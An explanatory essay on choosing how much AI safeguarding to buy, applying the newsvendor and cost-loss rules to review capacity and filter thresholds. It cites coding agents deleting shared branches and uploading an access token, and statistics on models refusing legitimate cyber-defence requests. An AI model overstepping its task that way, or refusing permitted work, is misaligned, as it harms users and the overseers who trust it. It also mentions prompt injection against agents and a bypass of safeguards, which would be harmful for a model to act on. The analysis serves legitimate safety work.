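# Choosing AI safeguards when the costs of error are unequal and the losses from failure are uncertain

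## What is being chosen, and how can the choice go wrong?

A safeguard is any measure that makes a failure of an AI system less likely or less harmful. Much of the current practical work on safeguards concerns AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks over many steps and act on other software, for example by editing files, sending emails or making payments. An agent that goes wrong may therefore have already changed something, where a chatbot would only have produced bad text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. In one case the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

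Whoever deploys such a system has to decide which safeguards to use and how much of each. Using too few lets failures through, while using too many uses up money and time and blocks work that would have been fine.

### The kinds of safeguard

Automated filters check what goes into an AI system or comes out of it, and block whatever looks harmful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates them as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Human approval works through checkpoints, where a person (or a program standing in for one) must agree before an AI agent continues. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting a database. However,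 people are slow and tend to trust automated systems too much.

Limits on access restrict the data, tools and systems that an agent can reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, shows why such limits are needed by describing an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. However, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that access rules can forbid a type of action, but usually not a harmful sequence of actions that are each permitted. A sandbox goes further by isolating the agent in an environment where it cannot affect anything outside. This protects well, but it rules out any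 job that requires changing something outside the sandbox.

Monitoring after the fact means logging what the agent does and auditing the logs later. It can't stop the first bad action, but it can keep the damage from growing and prevent a repeat.

The last option is to withhold the system, either entirely or from some uses and users. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask whether a tedious process needs an agent at all, since dropping the process may be safer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says an agent whose actions the deployer cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

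### Too little and too much

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that additional safeguards can reduce catastrophic failures while making a system less useful or more expensive. Under-provision means having less protection than events turn out to require, and over-provision means having more. Both depend on what happens after the choice is made. A firm can choose sensibly and still be under-provided on a bad day, and a careless firm can get through a quiet year with almost no protection, so the outcome is poor evidence of how good the choice was.

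Those two terms describe an amount of protection, while two others describe how a safeguard treats a single action. A miss (or false negative) is a harmful action that the safeguard lets through, and a false alarm (or false positive) is a harmless action that it blocks or sends for review. For a given safeguard, reducing misses generally increases false alarms, and vice versa.

Anthropic has published figures that show this trade-off fairly clearly. Its coding agent sends riskier actions to a classifier, a program that allows or blocks them. The first stage is a quick check with instructions to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

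| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but multiplies the misses by about two and a half. The percentages can't be compared directly to decide whether that is a good trade, partly because one is a share of harmless actions and the other a share of dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, an invented figure. The first stage alone would then raise about 850 false alarms and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. Both stages together would raise about 40 false alarms and miss between one and two dangerous actions. Adding the second stage would therefore let through roughly one more dangerous action and avoid interrupting about 800 harmless ones.

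Almost anybody would accept the one additional miss if it overwrote a scratch file, but the answer is much less clear if it wiped a customer database. The disruption from a false alarm also matters. In this system it is small, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route. It would be greater if a false alarm stopped a night's work.

The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

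### A firm with coding agents

In this simplified, invented example, a firm runs a fleet of coding agents. On an average day, 100 of their actions need careful review by a person, but the number varies. The firm must set its review capacity in advance because it cannot find and train competent reviewers on the day they are needed. Any actions beyond that capacity go ahead without careful review. (The firm could instead hold them until the next day, but that would delay the work.) Real reviewers make mistakes, but assume for now that these do not.

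*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Somebody therefore has to decide how much review to pay for.

A probability distribution lists the possible values of an uncertain quantity and the probability of each. A real one for this firm would have many more rows, but five are enough to show the idea.

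| Actions needing review in a day | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 30% | 40% |
| 100 | 30% | 70% |
| 120 | 20% | 90% |
| 160 | 10% | 100% |

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 + 0.1 × 160 = 100. The name is a little misleading, since there are exactly 100 actions on only three days in ten. An expected value need not even be a possible outcome (the expected value of one roll of a die is 3.5).

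A quantile is the value that a quantity stays at or below with a given probability. It can be read from the last column. The 70% quantile is 100, because on 70% of days the firm needs 100 reviews or fewer, and the 90% quantile is 120. Choosing a capacity therefore amounts to choosing a quantile. If the worst days brought 560 actions instead of 160, the expected value would rise from 100 to 140, but the 90% quantile would stay at 120.

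If the firm sets capacity at the average of 100 reviews a day, an average of 10 actions a day still go unreviewed, because the firm falls short by 20 on a fifth of its days and by 60 on a tenth of them. Unused capacity on quieter days also averages 10 reviews a day. Raising capacity to 120 reduces unreviewed actions to an average of 4 a day but increases average unused capacity to 24 reviews a day.

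So the firm pays for 20 more reviews a day and uses an average of 6 of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an unreviewed action costs compared with an idle reviewer, which the table does not show.

### How many, and how bad

It is uncertain both how many dangerous events will occur and how large the loss from each will be if the action goes unreviewed. These two unknowns are easy to confuse. The table counts actions that need a careful look, most of which will presumably prove harmless, so it doesn't directly measure either unknown.

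Two other firms each have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The first has 100 small mishaps a year at $1,000 each, so it can budget for the losses and watch them change as its safeguards improve. The second has a one-in-ten chance each year of a single mishap that costs $1 million. It has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of going five years without any loss, and its records would then look exactly like those of a firm with no problem.

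Losses from coding agents differ enormously in size. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harmful actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale ranks harms but doesn't measure their cost, so a 10 could easily cost a thousand times as much as a 7. If losses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average or the spread, a few events can matter more than all the rest combined.

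The two unknowns also call for different safeguards. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) separate prevention controls, which make failures less frequent, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Human review before an action is a prevention control. A database backup is a recovery control, since it can greatly reduce the harm from a deletion but doesn't make deletions less frequent. Reid and colleagues conclude that the same type of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, and that an organisation may reasonably accept more failures where the possible harm is minor. Where the stakes are high, they want more and stronger controls of both types, and they leave open whether those will be enough for the organisation to deploy the system.

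### Known and unknown probabilities

So far the firm's probabilities have been given in a table, but a real firm would have to obtain them itself. The economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A bet on a fair roulette wheel is a risk in this sense. Writers on AI safety mostly use "risk" more loosely, for the likelihood and severity of a harm taken together, and the two usages are easy to mix up.

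Ambiguity means not knowing the probabilities themselves, not just the outcome. It falls between a roulette wheel, where the odds are known, and total ignorance. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) established the term in decision theory and used a thought experiment to show that ambiguity affects people's choices. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is red. Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred the first urn, and they preferred it again when black was the winning colour.

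No single set of probabilities can explain both answers. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. Both can't be true, because the two chances must add up to one. The statistician Leonard Savage had built a theory in which a rational person's choices always fit some set of probabilities. When Ellsberg gave him these choices, Savage's answers violated his own theory, and he stood by them on reflection.

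Ellsberg described the common pattern as a kind of caution in which people don't expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. He thought this was reasonable, but he didn't think less of the minority who preferred the second urn, so the experiment doesn't prove that ambiguity always calls for more protection.

The firm with the coding agents could be facing either urn. Its table might summarise a year of records from the same agents doing the same work, or it might be an engineer's best guess after the firm switched to a new model last week. The expected value is 100 and the 90% quantile is 120 in both cases, but it would be strange to trust the two tables equally.

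The firm is also likely to know much more about how much review its agents need than about how much a bad miss costs. At 100 reviews a day, it collects thousands of observations within a couple of months, which should give it a fair idea of the workload, at least while the agents and their work stay the same. In that time it may see two or three serious losses, or none. The workload may therefore come close to risk in Knight's sense, while the cost of a bad miss remains highly ambiguous.

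The firm still has to choose a capacity before the week begins. Operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with practical decisions like this one, has a formula called the newsvendor rule that calculates the capacity from two costs and a table like the one above.

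## How does the newsvendor rule set the amount of protection?

The rule is named after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and running out means losing sales. The seller doesn't know what today's demand will be, but does know how often each level of demand occurs and how much each unsold copy or lost sale costs.

The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a banker's version of the newsvendor problem before it had that name, in *The mathematical theory of banking*, which he read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888. A bank with too little cash can't pay the depositors who turn up, while cash in the vault earns nothing. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) gave the problem its modern form in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. They wrote that inventories could include, besides goods, "disposable reserves of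 manpower as well as various stand-by devices", which is a fair description of a team of reviewers or a backup system.

### One more review slot

Take the firm that must fix its daily capacity for reviewing the actions of its coding agents. Call the capacity q and the number of reviews that the day turns out to need D. Let cₒ be the cost of one unit of over-provision (a review slot that nobody uses) and cᵤ the cost of one unit of under-provision (a needed review that nobody does). The expected cost of a day is then

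expected cost of q = cₒ × (average number of idle slots) + cᵤ × (average number of needed reviews not done).

The quickest way to find the cheapest q is to ask what one more slot would change. Write F(q) for the probability that the day needs q reviews or fewer. With that probability the extra slot sits idle and adds cₒ to the bill. Otherwise, with probability 1 − F(q), somebody uses it and the firm avoids cᵤ. So

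change in expected cost = cₒ × F(q) − cᵤ × (1 − F(q)).

The extra slot is worth having as long as this is negative, which is to say as long as F(q) is below cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ). F(q) can only rise as q rises, so the firm should keep adding slots until it reaches the point where

F(q) = cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ)

and then stop. The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. If the need comes in whole numbers, the two sides may never match exactly, and the firm takes the smallest capacity at which F(q) reaches the ratio.

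Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) point out in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* that multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The firm therefore doesn't need either cost in dollars if it knows how many times larger one is than the other.

Suppose an idle slot costs $10 and a needed review that nobody does costs $190 on average. The $190 is the average damage from the unreviewed action, $200, minus the $10 the firm saved by not paying for the slot. The critical ratio is 190/200, or 0.95. The costs below use the five-row table of daily need from the previous section.

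| Capacity | Average idle slots | Average needed reviews not done | Average daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | $2,000 |
| 120 | 24 | 4 | $1,000 |
| 140 | 42 | 2 | $800 |
| 160 | 60 | 0 | $600 |
| 180 | 80 | 0 | $800 |

The cheapest capacity is 160, as the rule predicts, since F(120) is only 0.90 and F(160) is 1.

A five-row table is crude, so textbooks usually work with the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the daily need is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, the 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which is 100 + 1.645 × 20, or about 133 slots. On an average day, the firm then pays for about 33 idle slots and leaves fewer than one needed review undone. The total cost is about $412, compared with about $1,600 at a capacity of 100.

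Given the costs, the firm is right to leave a quarter of the paid review time unused and still run short on one day in twenty, though both may look wrong to a manager. The two versions give different answers, 133 and 160, even though they have the same mean and critical ratio, because the bad days are worse in the five-row table.

### A single safeguard, yes or no

Many safeguards are all or nothing. For example, a firm either buys a backup system or it doesn't. Weather forecasters have a simpler rule for choices like this. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A user can pay C for protection against bad weather. Without protection, the user loses L if the bad weather comes and nothing if it doesn't.

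| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect | C | C |
| Don't protect | L | 0 |

If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protecting costs C whatever happens. So the user should protect when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year and fully prevents a $5 million loss has a C/L of 1%. A firm that puts the chance of the loss at 2% a year expects to lose $100,000 a year without the safeguard and should buy it. If the firm puts the chance at 0.5%, it expects to lose $25,000 and should not buy it. If the safeguard would stop only 60% of such losses, the threshold rises to about 1.7%, which is 1% divided by 0.6.

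The thresholds that Richardson collects from real decisions are low, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People in these trades should take precautions against events that will probably not happen, even though most of those precautions will look wasted.

C includes the work lost to a safeguard as well as the safeguard's price. Roulston retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf as a cost-loss problem, in which the villagers' main cost of responding is the work they could have done instead. Similarly, when an AI agent sits idle waiting for approval, C includes the work it could have done in that time.

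The newsvendor rule is the cost-loss rule applied to one slot after another. Each slot costs $10 and prevents $200 of damage on days when somebody needs it, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 10/200, or 5%. In the bell-curve example, the firm needs its 100th slot on about half of all days, its 120th on about 16% and its 133rd on about 5%, so it should stop buying there.

At least one AI reviewer behaves roughly as the cost-loss rule prescribes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Claude model was asked to check drafts of company financial figures. The model was told how often such drafts contained errors and could look up the true figures line by line. In almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which the costs stated in the prompt break even.

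### Where to set a filter

A filter that scores each action by risk needs a threshold above which it blocks. Suppose the score is the probability p that the action is harmful, that a false alarm costs A, and that a miss costs M. Blocking the action costs (1 − p) × A on average, and allowing it costs p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

p > A/(A + M).

If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $190, the filter should block anything with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. This threshold, A/(A + M), is one minus the critical ratio. It also matches C/L from the cost-loss table. There, a user who protects pays C even when the event happens, so a miss costs only L − C more than protecting would have. Substituting C for A and L − C for M gives C/L.

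The $190 is an average over very different actions, so a firm that can tell them apart should use different thresholds for them. If wiping a customer database would cost $1 million, the threshold for that action is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. To check that a score is accurate at that level, the firm would need hundreds of thousands of examples with known outcomes, so it is more practical to send every such action for review.

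Even at 5%, the rule works only under Richardson's condition that the probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. A biased score can still be useful because the firm can often correct it. If actions that score 5% turn out to be harmful 15% of the time, the firm can treat a score of 5% as a 15% chance of harm.

Some filters give a verdict without a score. The supplier has then already chosen a threshold, which implies a ratio of costs that may not suit the buyer. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were of no use to anyone whose C/L was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. A much wider range of users benefited when they got probabilities and set their own thresholds.

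A verdict-only filter can also perform quite differently on a new kind of failure. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content-safety filter from Meta, caught 85% of one curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an AI agent to find, it caught only 54%, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

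The same arithmetic can show whether to use the second stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, which cuts false alarms but adds misses. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, as assumed earlier, the second stage is worth having if a miss costs less than about 780 times as much as a false alarm. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, the break-even ratio would be about 7,800. A blocked agent usually finds another route within moments, so a false alarm may cost well under a dollar. At the higher rate of danger, the break-even cost of a miss could then be a few hundred dollars or less.

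Designers of AI monitors often start with a limit on one of the error rates instead. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, takes a set of safe runs, records the highest risk score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With 999 safe runs and a 5% budget for false alarms, the threshold is the 950th score. This is a quantile, as in the newsvendor rule, but it depends on the false-alarm budget instead of the costs of error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets the threshold to guarantee a maximum rate of either false alarms or misses.

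Inventory managers used to do much the same. Arrow and colleagues describe earlier writers who picked an acceptable probability of running out, and object that any such choice implies a view of how much damage a shortage does. They prefer to state the costs openly, but also recommend running the calculation backwards to check a guess. If the firm's directors refuse to run short on more than one day in a hundred, they are acting as if a needed review left undone cost $990 rather than $190, and they may decide on reflection that $990 is right.

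### The nearest work on AI

No published study appears to apply the newsvendor rule by name to the choice of AI safeguards. Studies that combine the newsvendor problem with AI usually have the AI place the orders. For example, *AIM-Bench* (2025) has language models play an inventory manager for 20 rounds and looks for biases in their orders.

Several papers weigh the two kinds of error in the same way without naming the newsvendor rule. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies this reasoning to regulators, who can wrongly block an AI system or wrongly allow one. If the loss from wrongly blocking is small enough relative to the loss from wrongly allowing, the regulator should block the system. If it is large enough, the regulator should allow the system. Between these two cases, Kaivanto finds that the best policy is to wait and monitor.

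*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an AI agent that can act on something in its memory, check it first, or abstain. In this setting, higher stakes don't always call for more checking. A perfect check is worthwhile at any stakes if it costs less than the needless abstentions it prevents. An imperfect check lets some errors through, so when the stakes are high enough it is better to abstain. The demand for checking can therefore rise with the stakes and then collapse. Under the newsvendor rule, a higher cost of under-provision always calls for more of the same protection, because the rule doesn't include the option of not deploying the system.

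Economists of information security use a different method to choose an amount, suited to cases where each additional dollar buys less protection. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) builds on a standard model by Gordon and Loeb. For the two families of safeguards that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, so a firm with an expected loss of $100,000 a year would spend at most about $37,000. Under the cost-loss rule, the same firm could reasonably pay up to $100,000, but only for a safeguard that removed the loss completely.

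*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) adds AI to a model of this sort. The best amount of defence is α(√(λθ) − 1), where α is how widely the firm deploys the AI, λ is the size of the loss from a breach, and θ is the capability of the system. The defence should equal α if λθ is 4 and 2α if λθ is 9. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on defences specific to AI.

### What the derivation takes for granted

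Review capacity resembles a stack of newspapers in the ways that matter most for the derivation. The firm decides how many hours of review to provide before it knows how many it will need, and it can't save unused hours for the next day. A filter is less like stock because it doesn't run out, however many actions it checks in a day. Access limits don't run out either. The firm chooses the threshold for a filter and how tight to make the access limits.

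The derivation also assumes that every unit of protection works equally well. That holds for newspapers, since the last copy in the stack is as good as the first, but not for reviewers, who get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for this in its threshold for referring actions to a person by modeling the person as less reliable as the load grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models a queue of cases that an AI system passes to people, treats human quality as perfect and constant and identifies fatigue as a topic for later research.

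The slots also protect against different levels of risk. If reviewers take the riskiest actions first, the ones they don't reach on a busy day are the least dangerous. If a skipped review then costs $40 on average instead of $190, the critical ratio falls to 0.8 and the best capacity to 117. According to *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), sorting well means considering, as well as risk, whether a reviewer could do anything about the error, how much the error matters and how long the review takes.

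The firm must also know the distribution of need, and that distribution must not change over time. Arrow and colleagues assumed both. They supposed the organisation had estimated the distribution from past samples, and they left open how to revise the stock as new observations arrive. A firm that changed its AI model last week has few samples of need under the new model.

Even a long record can mislead if it doesn't show the whole need. A shop that sells out records its sales, but not how many more customers would have bought. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate how much damage this can do. If past stock was always below some level, no amount of sales data collected that way can show how far demand exceeds that level. Deliberately overstocking on a few days helps a lot. In one of their settings, replacing five of 50 observations with days of ample stock cut the worst-case excess cost of a standard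 method by about 61%.

The firm with the coding agents can count the actions that its reviewers didn't get to, but not the dangerous ones that nobody flagged. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this problem on online platforms, where people review only the posts that a filter sends them. A harmful post that the filter doesn't send them may never be recorded.

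The newsvendor rule assumes that demand doesn't depend on how much is stocked, but attackers respond to safeguards. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then reacts. In this model, the benefit of finding and repairing weaknesses faster includes its effect on the attacker's behavior, and enough investment stops the attack altogether. The amount of protection needed can also change in response to safeguards when there is no attacker. If reviews come back quickly, engineers may hand more work to the agents and fill the firm's new review capacity.

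The rule as derived minimises average cost, which suits a firm that makes the same choice every day and can absorb the losses. A company that would go bankrupt from a single $5 million loss has good reason to buy protection even when the probability of that loss is below 1%. Richardson notes this limit in the cost-loss model too.

The rule also requires each unit of shortage to cost the same. Arrow and colleagues also allowed for a fixed penalty for any shortage, however small. Suppose a contract fines the firm $10,000 for every day on which it leaves any needed review undone, and the firm has no other shortage costs. One more slot then avoids the fine only on days when the firm would otherwise be exactly one review short. A slot that costs $10 is worth buying while the chance of such a day is above 0.1%, a test that doesn't use the critical ratio. In the bell-curve example, the best capacity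 is 149.

Finally, the firm has to know both costs to use the rule. Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, includes in the definition of the problem that the economic consequences of having too much and too little are known. The firm can work out the $10 from its payroll, but for the $190 it would have to estimate how often an unreviewed action does harm and how much that harm costs.

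## Are the costs of too little and too much protection known, and who bears them?

A firm can see the cost of an idle reviewer in its payroll, but no accounts show the cost when a safeguard blocks harmless work or makes it worse. Researchers and developers have started to count how often this happens, but they rarely estimate the cost in money.

### Counting false alarms

Computer security is a useful example because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and all of these refusals were false alarms because every request came from a defender.

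Models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and none of the requests to read logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised seems to have made refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that made this claim, but 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers reworded them to remove it.

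These figures need some care. The three models date from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%, so the average says little about a current model. The software that detected refusals was also too eager. In a sample of 200 answers it flagged 50% as refusals where human readers found 35%, which makes the published rates upper bounds. (The sample evidently held far more refusals than the full set, so it would be wrong to scale the 12.2% down by the same fraction.)

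A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals do. A student who rewords a refused question loses a few seconds, but a refusal that leaves a server open during an attack does a lot of harm. In the second case, an overly strict AI safeguard has left the server underprotected. The paper mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have helped estimate the harm, but it reports no result.

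Claude Fable 5 is a larger and more recent case. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and were "still stricter than would be ideal".

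The 5% is an upper limit on false alarms, because it includes requests that Anthropic wanted to catch. It is also an average over very different users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. A biologist would have been switched to the weaker model all day, while a novelist might never have noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

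The loudest complaints, though, concerned a safeguard that was expected to affect very few users. If a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, Anthropic planned to make the answer worse without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Critics replied that nobody could trust a model that might be underperforming in secret. Anthropic gave in the next day and had such requests switch openly to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Fortune (2026). Judged only by the number of affected requests, the safeguard would have seemed to do very little harm.

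Anthropic has since tightened some safeguards and loosened others. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block, and says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In late June, the company added a classifier to stop a newly reported way of bypassing its cybersecurity safeguards, and accepted that it would flag more routine coding. In August, it cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, while checking that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This suggests that most of the biology blocks at launch were false alarms.

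Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, with the next version, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in its coding tool. This drop is harder to interpret because it came partly from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that Anthropic previously meant to block now go through.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of how much performance users lose when safeguards switch them to a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap is about five percentage points, but the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. The comparison also doesn't measure how much a passed task is worth.

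Anthropic says that without the broad biology filter, it would have had to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. Both options may be overprotective, but a filter that blocks too much can do less harm than withholding the model from everyone.

### Pricing a missed action

A miss is harder to price because the firm has to estimate damage that usually doesn't happen. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating it from traces, which are logs of everything an agent did during a task. The paper calls this method trace-economic underwriting. Underwriting is how an insurer decides what to charge for a risk.

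Software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it touches, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly the logs would tie any harm to the agent. The score for irreversibility multiplies all the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The risk of the whole task, R, is 0.6 times the average score plus 0.4 times a measure of the worst actions, and a standard curve turns R into a probability of failure:

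p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

Multiplying the chance of failure, p, by the value at stake gives an expected loss. In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a conversion on a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The edit to the program scores 0.081 and the conversion scores 0.621, so the average is 0.070. The measure of the worst actions is 0.621, and R comes to 0.29. That gives a 22% chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of about $6,450. An insurance contract would reduce this by the deductible and cap it at a limit.

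The constants 3 and 6 are defaults that each industry is meant to adjust with its own data, and they greatly affect the estimates. With 4 in place of 3, the same task has a 9% chance of failure and an expected loss of about $2,800.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Prices based on the traces differed from the expected loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product. However, the simulation generates each trace from the true chance of failure plus some noise, so part of this accuracy comes from the simulation's design. The method did less well on real traces. On 5,000 records of coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it would pick the more dangerous of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

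On 1,000 real coding traces, Xu and colleagues required review only where the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review, which is the cost-loss rule. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, and required intervention in 18.8% of tasks. A fixed list of dangerous tools required intervention in 25.7% of tasks and left that average loss at about $5,000. The actions in the traces were real, but Xu and colleagues set the size of the losses from scenarios and 31 public cases, because no record of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the dollar amounts.

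They therefore present their results as a guide to which policies do better, not as prices to charge. Even good prices would cover only losses that someone can claim for, which leaves out harm above the contract's limit and harm that nobody can trace to the agent. The method also works only for agents with a fixed role and comparable histories, so it excludes agents that do open-ended work.

A large pool of customers does not protect an insurer if one faulty model update hits all of them. Suppose such an update has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would raise the average loss per customer from $500 to $50,000. The insurer's average loss per customer then has a standard deviation of about $4,900, however many customers it has. Xu and colleagues conclude that such losses need explicit limits, reinsurance or a public backstop.

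### Declared ratios

Designers who have measured neither cost can still state a ratio between them. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on AI agents while they work and requires its users to state how strict each check should be. Its economic example assigns a cost of 1 to blocking a valid action, 5 to referring an action to a person and 100 to missing a violation. Besanson says these numbers are only illustrative, and a sample specification for a purchasing agent in the same paper uses 50 for a miss. Under the filter rule from the previous section, that change raises the threshold for blocking from about 1% to about 2%, and there are no data for choosing between them.

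Besanson calculates that, leaving referrals aside, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 5% of all actions is worthwhile if it cuts misses by more than 0.04% of all actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, that reduction equals 40% of the dangerous actions.

The three cost figures also look odd together, because referring an action to a person costs 5 and blocking it never costs more than 1. The lowest-cost policy is therefore never to refer anything, yet in Besanson's own simulation the system refers about 160 of every 1,000 purchase orders. Costs measured in a system that relies so much on referrals would probably not make referring always more costly than blocking.

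Declaring a ratio is still better than hiding it in a filter's settings, because people who disagree with a declared ratio can say so. They may also want to know how much their disagreement matters.

### How much a wrong cost matters

The exact cost of a missed review can matter surprisingly little when choosing review capacity. In the bell-curve example, where an idle slot costs $10 and a missed review $190, the critical ratio is 0.95 and the best capacity is 133. If a missed review costs $1,990, the ratio rises to 0.995 and the best capacity to 152. At $19,990 they are 0.9995 and 166, so making a missed review about a hundred times more expensive raises the best capacity by only about a quarter.

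This happens because the bell curve thins out so quickly. The quantiles that the firm needs are 1.645, 2.576 and 3.291 standard deviations above the mean, so the first tenfold increase in cost adds 19 slots and the next adds 14. (With a heavy tail the steps would be much larger.)

A small change in capacity can still greatly change the average daily cost. The table shows this cost, to the nearest $10, for each capacity and each possible cost of a missed review.

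| True cost of a missed review | Capacity 133 | Capacity 152 | Capacity 166 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $190 | $410 | $530 | $660 |
| $1,990 | $1,160 | $580 | $670 |
| $19,990 | $8,580 | $1,110 | $710 |

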